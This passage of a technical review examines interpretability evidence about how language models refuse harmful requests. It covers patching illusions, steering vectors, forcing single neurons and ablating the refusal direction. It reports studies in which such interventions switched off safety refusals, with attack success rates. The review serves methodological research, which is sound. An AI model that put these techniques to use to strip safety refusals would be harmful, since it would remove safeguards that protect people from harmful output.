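Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. They trained a direction inside one MLP layer so that swapping activations along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. This swap removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the entire layer's activations, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. They split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights map to zero and a part that reaches the rest of the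 model. Swapping along the connected part alone removed only 13.5% of the preference. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, with the full direction removing 140.7% of the preference and the connected part removing 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

MLP layers are especially prone to this because they compress their output. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. The usual refusal direction is less vulnerable because it lies in the residual stream and is computed by averaging activations rather than trained to flip an output. Researchers run a greater risk if they train a direction inside an MLP layer until swapping it flips refusal, then claim to have found where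 the model represents harm.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented the training method that Makelov and colleagues used, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they argue that the test for illusions would also reject the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. In the small network, that direction is $h_3$, or $(0, 0, 1)$, and its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that swapping along the connected part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas swapping along the full direction raises it to 5.

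This calculation doesn't apply to the test as Makelov and colleagues defined it, because they swap along directions of length 1 and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives a patched state of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes it. However, the misleading direction passes too, because the network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, and both candidates have a component along it. We can use the small network to explain how the problem arises, but not to determine whether the test detects it.

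Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The swap that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three components that each remove half of a preference would together reliably reverse it. Makelov and colleagues are right that a partial shift is good evidence that a component contributes, just as gate A contributes to a margin that stays positive without it, but Wu and colleagues are right that it is poor evidence that the component controls what the model does.

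Wu and colleagues also criticize Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model output one particular answer. Researchers who train a direction to flip refusal should therefore test it on requests they did not use in training.

The deeper disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see these directions as real features of how the network arranges its representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network, rotating the hidden layer swaps which direction is labeled misleading and which genuine, so the labels depend on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in a real model, such a change of coordinates would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

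Much of the dispute over refusal disappears once researchers specify what they are claiming. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still be used to control refusal, but a successful partial swap can't show that the direction carries refusal in normal operation.

### Finding a location and editing there

Makelov and colleagues report that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a small edit to a model's weights can change a fact, such as the location of a landmark, whether or not those weights seem to store it. If patching showed where a model keeps a piece of knowledge or a behaviour, one would expect edits to work best there.

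To explain this, Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction has roughly the same effect as a suitable rank-one edit. The edits in question are rank-one, meaning that each changes how a weight matrix responds to a single direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact.

Some of the mismatch may also come from how the facts were located. The work that popularized such edits located them by adding random noise to the landmark's name and then restoring activations layer by layer. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the name with another landmark's, the clear peak in the middle layers mostly vanished. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced name. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend swapping in a similar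 name.

The same caution applies to Reblitz-Richardson's edit of one layer's weights in OLMo-3. The edit eliminated refusal on his test requests, but that does not show that refusal originates in that layer or that an edit elsewhere would have failed.

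## Evidence from amplifying or forcing activity

Researchers who amplify a component choose how active to make it, so they can push its activity well beyond anything a swap would supply, because the values in a swap all come from real runs of the model.

### Adding a vector or fixing a value

In activation addition, researchers add a scaled vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, write this as

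$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s$$

Here $h$ is the state, $s$ is a vector such as the refusal direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the intervention, which is the same for every request.

Researchers can also fix the activation $a$ of a neuron or sparse autoencoder feature at a chosen value $m$, regardless of the input. If a neuron writes along a vector $v$, this shifts the residual stream by $(m - a)\,v$, so the size of the shift depends on the neuron's original activation. Suppose that activation is 5 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Fixing it at 0 is an ordinary zero ablation. Fixing it at 5 changes nothing on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it gives later layers the value that a harmful request would produce. Fixing it at 20 gives later layers a value that neither kind of request produces.

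### Refusal on harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues found that adding a vector made a model refuse harmless requests, which shows that the vector is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. Researchers can therefore use it to control refusal, but the model may not normally refuse by that route, just as no ordinary request turns on gate B in the four-unit model once its input is cut. A vector that only raised the logit of "Sorry" just before the reply would also pass the test.

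In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) claim only that a feature mediates refusal, meaning that intervening on it reliably changes the model's behavior. They allow that the feature may do other things and that other features may also mediate refusal. They fixed one such feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at two high values.

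| Measure | Unaltered | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unsafe prompts | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Refusal of safe prompts | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

At the higher value, the refusal rate rose by 38 percentage points on unsafe prompts and by 62 on safe ones. A feature fixed at one value is the same for both kinds of prompt, so any remaining difference in refusal must come from the rest of the model. At these values, the feature also affects much more than refusal, since benchmark scores fell even though the model refused none of the questions.

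### Does the added vector recreate a natural state?

An added vector would be better evidence of how a model normally works if it put the model in a state the model reaches on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on tasks unrelated to refusal. They trained a model to keep a running record of its state through a sequence of moves, then edited that record internally. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% to 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the edited value as a record of the state.

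Ordinary steering vectors did much worse. Shih and colleagues used one vector to make a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense and another to make a Llama model translate into Spanish. Both worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's natural states with and without the task. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. The Llama model responded mainly to the correct vector, while the Qwen model also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

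Refusal vectors may be closer to natural size. Cheng and colleagues added the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests at its full length, and their three models refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests. But they added it at every position in the text, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches none that any prompt produces.

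They also traced how the vector takes effect. About a tenth of the connections after the point where the vector was added accounted for 85% of the effect. In the two models where they compared vectors found by three different methods, the vectors relied on largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Attention scores determine how much a head takes from each position. Freezing them at their unsteered values reduced the effect by only 8.8%, while freezing the content that the heads move reduced it by 64%.

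Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs with unsteered ones, so they mapped how the steering vector works. An ordinary refusal may work differently. To refuse the request about the fake parking fine, the model has to bring information forward from words such as "fake" and "trick". A vector that is already present at every position may make that step unnecessary.

### Forcing a single neuron

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that forcing the activity of any one of several neurons can switch refusal off. With one neuron forced in each of seven open models, an average of 91.7% of replies to harmful requests were coherent and contained no refusal.

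This is good evidence that refusal in these models is fragile. Kazemi and colleagues call the intervention suppression, but it forces a neuron beyond its usual range, which is a different experiment from removing it. In the earlier example of two gates that each add 4 to the refusal margin, removing gate A lowers the margin from 6 to 2, and the model still refuses. Forcing A to contribute −6 lowers the margin to −4, and the model complies even though gate B still adds 4. A researcher who only forced A would conclude that A alone controls refusal, although the model can refuse without it.

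Fixed values also lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 percentage points on average, and by 18.2 in the largest Llama model. A version that adjusted to each prompt lowered them by only 0.6 points and ended refusal almost as often, so the loss of refusal doesn't depend on general damage to the model. However, the adjusted version intervenes only weakly on harmless prompts, and exam questions are mostly harmless, so the small drop provides little evidence about what else changes when the intervention is at full strength.

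In one model, forcing any one of three neurons ended refusal, which is evidence against a unique gate. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that there are multiple refusal gates. This result doesn't show whether the model needs all the gates at once or only one of them, because a strong enough push on one neuron could overpower the rest in either case. Distinguishing the two requires removing the neurons one at a time and together.

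Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that any one of several distinct directions is enough to control safety refusals in two models, and that these directions work about equally well. The directions did not fully control refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything.

### Liu's control window

The same neuron can appear to do nothing, to control a behavior or to wreck the text, depending on how hard researchers push it. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a way to compare doses between neurons and models. If a neuron writes along $v$ and the residual stream is in state $h$, a dose $t$ changes the state to $h + t\,v$. The useful quantity is the size of the push relative to the size of the state:

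$$g = \frac{t\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Later layers normalize the stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters is therefore how far the push turns the state towards $v$. Liu measures this with the cosine of the angle between them. Since $v$ usually starts out almost perpendicular to the state, the push and the state form the two short sides of a right triangle, and

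$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

Adding a vector half the size of the state gives a cosine of 0.45 between the resulting state and the added vector. A vector equal in size to the state gives 0.71, and one twice the state's size gives 0.89. The cosine can't exceed 1, so further increases in the vector's size raise it by less and less. Measurements in six models were within 0.02 of this curve.

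Liu then defines two thresholds on the cosine. At the trigger, the behavior changes. At the collapse ceiling, the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. A neuron can control the behavior coherently only if the trigger comes first:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{trigger}} < \cos\theta_{\text{collapse}}$$

The clearest case is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that, when pushed, makes the model multiply two numbers it was asked to add. The model adds below a cosine of about 0.3 and multiplies above it, until the text breaks down near 0.84. Refusal changed more gradually. In Gemma 3 4B, the text broke down at a cosine of only about 0.3, before refusal could change.

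A test at one fixed dose is weak evidence either way. If nothing happens, the dose may have been too small, and if the text breaks down, a smaller dose might have controlled the behavior. Liu expected one neuron only to disrupt the text, because a fixed-value test had done so, but testing a range of doses showed that the neuron controlled refusal.

### How much the control window predicts

Liu concedes that the inequality is "close to a definition". Coherent control means that the behavior changes while the text stays coherent, which just means the state is past one threshold and short of the other. Liu replies that the account is still testable because researchers can estimate the thresholds before they intervene. The account would be wrong if a neuron's trigger lay below its predicted ceiling but no dose gave coherent control, or if the text collapsed far below that ceiling.

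To test this, Liu recorded predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before pushing any of them. The predictions about whether coherent control was possible were correct for 11 neurons. Ten could be controlled, so always answering "yes" would have scored 10. The predicted ceilings were off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Liu treats as the main result.

The reply is only partly convincing. Liu calibrated the ceiling by pushing random neurons in each model family until the text collapsed. This calibration implies nearly the same ceiling, between about 0.81 and 0.86, for all the Qwen and Llama models, so an error of 0.14 would be more informative if compared with the error from guessing one typical value per family. The trigger is even harder to predict. Liu estimates it from the type of behavior, and an attempt to predict it from the effects of small doses failed.

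No neuron met Liu's conditions for refuting the account, but those conditions exclude neurons for which the model's behavior never responds to the intervention. Two neurons that Liu had expected to control refusal were excluded for this reason. The control window is useful for choosing and reporting doses, but so far it does little to predict which neurons control refusal.

### Why gradient scores miss controlling neurons

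Gradient scores can miss controlling neurons for a different reason from the flat probability curve described earlier. A gradient measures the effect of a very small push, and the neurons that Liu studied often have almost no effect until the push is large. Suppose pushing a neuron by $t$ changes the refusal margin to

$$M(t) = 6 - 2t^2$$

At $t = 0$ the gradient is zero, so attribution ranks the neuron last. The margin is 4 at $t = 1$ and −2 at $t = 2$, where the model complies. Liu explains that such neurons write in directions that have little direct effect on the next word, and that later layers then amplify the change, sometimes over several words.

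Gradient scores are also biased toward neurons that write long vectors. Those neurons turn the state quickly, so they tend to reach the collapse ceiling at small doses. In Qwen2.5 3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of four known controllers, and 15 of the 20 did nothing useful. A screen that used no gradients recovered all four, but this is weaker evidence for the screen because Liu generally found controllers with the same kind of screen. Liu limits the conclusion to simple gradients and doesn't claim that integrated gradients would fail.

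### Fluent replies without substance

A model that stops refusing may still not provide what the user asked for. Liu pushed the activity of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron at a time, on 24 harmful requests. One judge counted coherent replies that did not refuse, and a stricter judge counted only replies with specific, usable content.

With one neuron, 62% of replies were coherent and did not refuse (95% interval 43% to 79%), but none contained usable content (95% interval 0% to 14%). With a second neuron, 62% of replies also did not refuse, and 17% contained usable content. Only three of the six neurons led to substantive compliance in most cases. In a Qwen model, one neuron removed the refusal opener almost every time but never produced a coherent reply that complied.

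Researchers could describe the first of these neurons as controlling refusal or as having almost no effect on it, depending on how they define refusal. The rubric in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts an on-topic reply that omits the harmful specifics as a refusal, so under that rubric the neuron may hardly have reduced refusal at all. The definition also matters for Kazemi and colleagues' results, because their main judge required only a coherent non-refusal. They checked its verdicts with Llama Guard, which flagged a similar share of replies as unsafe, but Liu warns that such classifiers flag more replies than the strict judge would. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about refusal than about how much harmful help the altered models give.

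### Doses and random directions in small models

Steering with random vectors of the same length helps show whether an effect comes from the steering vector's direction or only from its size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei studied three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and used this control on two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. The models refused factual questions they couldn't answer, such as questions about events after their training, so the results may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests.

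Kazei fitted a refusal direction for each model and shifted the state along it once, just before the reply began. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, with the size of the shift given as a multiple of the state's length.

| Push towards refusal | Reply opens like a refusal | Judge labels the reply a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
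| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

The push almost always produced a refusal opener such as "As of 2024", but the model usually went on to answer. At the two smaller doses, three random directions and a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced refusal openers at most 40% of the time and responses judged to be refusals at most 13% of the time, so the specific direction matters. But at a dose larger than the state itself, one random direction turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, so a large enough push can change refusal even in a random direction.

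Kazei also forced the reply to begin with "As" without intervening on the model's internal state. The judge labelled 37% of those replies refusals, about as many as when pushing along the direction. Thirty questions are too few to show that the two interventions are equivalent, but the direction's effect may come entirely from changing the first word. In that case, the direction controls how a refusal opens, and the decision to refuse could happen elsewhere.

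In Gemma 2 2B, the first experiment turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but the added vector was about six times as long as the model's hidden state. Kazei repeated the experiment with vectors shorter than the hidden state and turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. Subtracting vectors of these shorter lengths left at least 26 of Gemma's 30 refusals in place, so the direction could induce some refusals but did little to undo existing ones. A study that only added the direction would have missed this.

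The evidence for Llama 3.2 3B is inconclusive. The model refused nearly every question about recent events that it couldn't answer, which left only 12 wrong answers to test. Kazei tested it only with pushes (vectors added to the hidden state) that were longer than the hidden state itself. The largest push turned most of the 12 answers into refusals in either direction, and the model's usual refusal openers disappeared. This seems to be an effect of the push's size, and without smaller pushes or random directions for comparison, we can't tell whether the direction has any specific effect.

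## Interventions that push a model outside its normal states

Some of Kazei's pushes were longer than the state they acted on, so the results were unlikely to resemble states that a prompt produces. Much smaller interventions can also create off-distribution states, which are internal states that ordinary inputs do not produce. Later layers learned to process ordinary states, so their response to off-distribution states can be poor evidence of how the model normally refuses.

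### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and ordinary prompts produce only states within a distance of 5 from $(0, 0)$. One prompt gives the state $(5, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 5)$. If a researcher copies $x$ from the first run into the second, the state becomes $(5, 5)$. Each value comes from a real run, but the combined state is about 7.07 from $(0, 0)$, which is outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

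Now suppose a later neuron computes

$$u = \max(0,\; x + y - 8)$$

On ordinary states, $x + y$ never exceeds 7.07, so the neuron never activates. On the patched state, its activation is 2. If the neuron raises the refusal margin, the patch can make the model refuse through a neuron that plays no part in ordinary refusals.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping individual coordinates between a model's normal states can produce a state outside the normal set whenever that set is convex (without holes or dents), unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Copying the whole state at one position avoids this problem there, but the rest of the text still comes from a different prompt.

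They then measured how far three common methods move a model's states. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average states, as researchers do with the refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder replaces a state with a reconstruction built from its learned features. Distributed alignment search learns which subspace to swap so that the output changes as intended. Makelov and colleagues used this method to train their misleading directions.

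For each method, Grant and colleagues compared edited states from a Llama-based model with the natural states that the edit was supposed to imitate. They mainly measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. None of the tasks involved refusal, and the team says the result shows only that the edited states diverge from natural ones, not that claims based on these methods are wrong.

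### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, for example, the disconnected unit had no effect on the output. Divergence is also harmless if an edit changes a coordinate from 3 to 1 and later layers use only its sign. The output stays the same, even though the new value may never normally occur alongside the other coordinates' values. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still mislead someone studying individual weights inside that layer.

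The harmful cases involve a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that has two classes, relabelled here as "refuse" and "comply". It reads four numbers, computes three units, and refuses if the units add up to more than zero:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
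$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

There are two ordinary refusing states and two ordinary complying states. The average refusing state minus the average complying state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The last two rows of the table show the result of adding this difference to each complying state.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
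|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refusing, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complying, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complying, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complying, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complying, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit produces a refusal in both cases. In the first, the refusal goes through $u_3$, which is inactive in every ordinary run. In the second, it goes through $u_1$, as some ordinary refusals do. A researcher who only counted refusals would give the edit a perfect score and miss this difference.

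Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited state to the nearest point between the natural refusing states. The refusal then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from the divergence. In their own example, however, this check removes too much. Both edited states move to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two refusing states, and the circuit gives that average a total of 0, so the check also removes the refusal that went through an ordinary unit. The example also shows a risk of mean ablation, because the average of several natural states may be a state that no prompt produces.

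An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal below 1 can't switch the output to a third option in ordinary runs. After the edit, it does so at 0.75 and above. An edit to a chat model that looks harmless on plain requests might also change the model's behaviour under a different system prompt. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but concede that nobody can test every context.

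### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise divergence while training an alignment. If $\hat h$ is the edited state, they add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

where $h_{CL}$ is the average of natural states that have the properties the swap should produce. If a swap is supposed to turn a formal, harmless request into a formal, harmful one, the target is the average state on formal, harmful requests.

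In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate. In a small synthetic network with ten classes, applying the loss only to the directions that carried the causal variables reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% with ordinary training and 99.9% with the new loss. Alignments trained this way were also more accurate on classes left out of their training. Across 30 alignments, differences in divergence accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

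The remedy reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The remedy also doesn't apply directly to the standard refusal direction, which researchers compute by averaging rather than training.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from a model's normal states can at least identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Switching the pathways off then showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

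Two measures of distance from natural data, including one that Grant and colleagues had used, were poor at identifying these false successes. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it was 0.21 to 0.46, and a value below 0.5 means that interventions that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural data than those that worked properly.

Liu and Chen's alternative is to hold each neuron in later layers within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same output, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This identified false successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, which is what the test is designed to detect. In a harder version, every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as with the point $(5, 5)$. The AUROC then fell to between 0.39 and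 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some settings, but no version of the test was reliable in all of them.

### Toward zero, a mean or a fitted constant

Ablation also puts a model in a new state that depends on the replacement value. Li and Janson divide spoofing, the harm done by a misleading replacement, into two kinds. The replacement may make the model treat one prompt like another, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

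Their fitted constant does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the prompt. A random replacement can't do better on average, because its average damage is at least as high as the damage from its best single value. They compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from swaps between prompts that differed only in the names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the fitted constant.

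The choice of replacement value also affects how complete a proposed mechanism looks. In GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside a circuit of 1,000 connections with fitted constants left 62% less error than using means and 88% less than using resampled values. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later included fitted constants among its replacements. Other researchers rerun their experiments with a second replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its zero ablations with means because zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Fitting a constant limits the damage, but the constant need not be a value that any prompt produces.

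Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, applied a similar argument to the refusal direction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their point is that "no refusal" need not correspond to a coordinate of zero. They replace each state's coordinate along the direction with its average on harmless requests:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot \mu_B)\,\hat r$$

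Here $\mu_B$ is the average harmless state. In the earlier example, where harmless requests normally had a coordinate of 3, this affine version sets every request's coordinate to 3 instead of 0.

Marshall and colleagues compared projection toward zero with the affine version in ten models. The results differed most in a model based on RWKV, a recurrent design without attention. Projection toward zero made it write strings of digits and fragments of words, while the affine version gave fluent text. Arditi and colleagues had good results with projection toward zero on 13 transformers, so zero is sometimes close enough to an ordinary value.

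Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, later explained some of the failures in transformers. They studied eight chat models and intervened only at the end of the network, where they could calculate the effect on the next token exactly. All the states there share a large component. If the refusal direction overlaps with it, projecting the states to zero along that direction disturbs ordinary text and has less effect on what distinguishes harmful requests.

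In Llama 3.2 3B, 86% of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal after projection removed the refusal direction, and only 10% were fluent and harmful. An affine correction, which removes the same direction toward the harmless average, raised the share of fluent, harmful replies to about 69%. The null result therefore came from projection's reference point, though a researcher could have read it as evidence that the direction hardly mattered. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the affine correction made 28% of harmless replies worse and only 4.5% better, according to a judge model. This doesn't directly contradict Marshall and colleagues, who intervened near the middle of their models.

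### When broken text looks like compliance

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested whether models with very different designs share a refusal direction by taking a direction from one model, rotating it into another model's space and removing it there. Removing a direction transferred from Llama 3.1 8B raised attack success on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, from 10.5% to 44.0%, and every reply was coherent. Removing a random direction instead gave 9.0%.

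Transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral 7B seemed to work even better, with attack success of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent. The judge, a safety classifier, had counted broken text as compliance. The paper rightly withheld the result as evidence for its causal claim, since at most 3% of the replies could have been intelligible harmful answers. Counting broken text as compliance can also make a defence look useless. One steering method that the paper tested appeared to leave attack success at 100%, but it had reduced most replies to repetition.

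Other judges make the opposite mistake and label broken text harmful. Dang and Ngo gave two classifiers the same 120 degenerate replies from Gemma 2 9B. Llama Guard labelled 98.3% of them harmful, while the HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% harmful. The two agreed on fluent replies. Judged by Llama Guard, projection toward zero had an attack success rate of 64.8%, against 18.4% for a corrected edit that kept the text fluent. When Dang and Ngo counted broken replies as failures, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, so the 46-point difference came entirely from broken text.

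A coherence gate checks for replies that an intervention has broken. The one in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) rejects replies that are very short, repeat themselves, or consist mainly of punctuation or filler. Such rules miss fluent but irrelevant replies. The measured compliance rate can also depend heavily on how researchers treat rejected replies. If an intervention breaks 90 of 100 replies and 8 of the other 10 comply, the rate is 80% when researchers drop the broken replies and 8% when they count them as failures. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) dropped them, which removed about 24% of outputs at one layer. Wang and colleagues, in their work on the dimensionality of refusal, counted them as failures. *Compositional Unalignment* excludes them but reports how many replies passed, so readers can calculate both rates.

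Fluent text doesn't show that the internal state was normal, either, because a state can leave the normal range well before the text collapses, as it did in the circuits above. General benchmarks are even less sensitive. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no edit changed accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by more than 0.7 points, but one edit substantially changed 88% of a model's answers to harmless requests.

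### Measuring the disturbance

The simplest internal check compares an edited activation with the original by length and cosine similarity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 and lengths within about 10% of the original. These results rule out a grossly oversized edit, but cosine is not very sensitive here. Most pairs of natural activations in that study had cosines of at least 0.997, so activations from quite different questions would also look almost identical. A small change along a direction that later layers amplify could easily pass this check.

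Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much activations normally vary in each direction. With $\mu$ as the mean activation and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, it is

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its distance $D$ is above 2, and labels the divergence harmful if the patch produced at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Both rules are doubtful. For roughly normal data with $d$ dimensions, an ordinary activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 for 100 dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation. The second rule treats a large effect as a sign of a spurious mechanism, but a genuine mechanism should also have a large effect. Even a well-calibrated distance could miss false successes, since Liu and Chen found that these can lie close to natural data.

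Equal-strength controls are more useful because they test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Sometimes a random direction produces much of the effect. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, removing a transferred refusal direction from an RWKV model raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%. *Compositional Unalignment* compared directions in two versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that accepts images. In one version, intervening along a random direction lowered measured safety by 11.6 points, and a difference-of-means direction lowered it by 13.7. In the other, the random direction lowered it by 10.1 points and the difference-of-means direction by only 1.7. Over 90% of replies passed the coherence gate in each case, so the gate alone would not have exposed the problem.

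"Equal strength" is hard to define, because two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, adjusts its controls until they change the next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does. But a control direction that has little effect on later layers may then have to be scaled up so much that it also pushes the model off-distribution. Controls are also informative only if the intervention did what the researchers intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of coding the removal of one head removes a slice of all the heads' mixed output. Using a correct ablation, Huang compared the five strongest heads with 1,000 draws of random heads, including heads from the same layers, and measured the effects on held-out data.

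A differencing design subtracts the effect on prompts where the component shouldn't matter. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) did this with ungrammatical and grammatical sentences. For refusal, let $\Delta$ be the fall in the refusal margin:

$$\big(\Delta^{\text{target}}_{\text{harmful}} - \Delta^{\text{target}}_{\text{harmless}}\big) - \big(\Delta^{\text{random}}_{\text{harmful}} - \Delta^{\text{random}}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

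Suppose removing the target lowers the margin by 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, a difference of 4. If the random control lowers it by 1.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5, the remaining effect is $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. This subtraction works if the general disruption adds the same amount in each condition. It can fail if harmful and harmless requests start from states that react differently to the same intervention.

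### Can matched controls cancel the shock?

Every experiment arguably disturbs what it studies, but a good control can remove the effect of the disturbance, as a placebo group does in a drug trial. Some studies include good controls of this kind. In the study of verbal confidence, patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position caused about the same drift from normal activations but restored none. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing the direction for a false answer corrected 11 of 25 replies and made 3 worse. Removing the direction for the true answer changed 12 replies but corrected none.

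These controls are good evidence that general disruption did not cause the effect, but they can't rule out a specific hidden pathway. In the example with $u = \max(0, x + y - 8)$, suppose the state has thousands of other coordinates. A random push of the same length would almost never raise $x + y$ above 8, so the control would show no effect, and subtracting it would not remove the misleading refusal. The study of verbal confidence accordingly claims only that its comparison rules out generic off-distribution artefacts.

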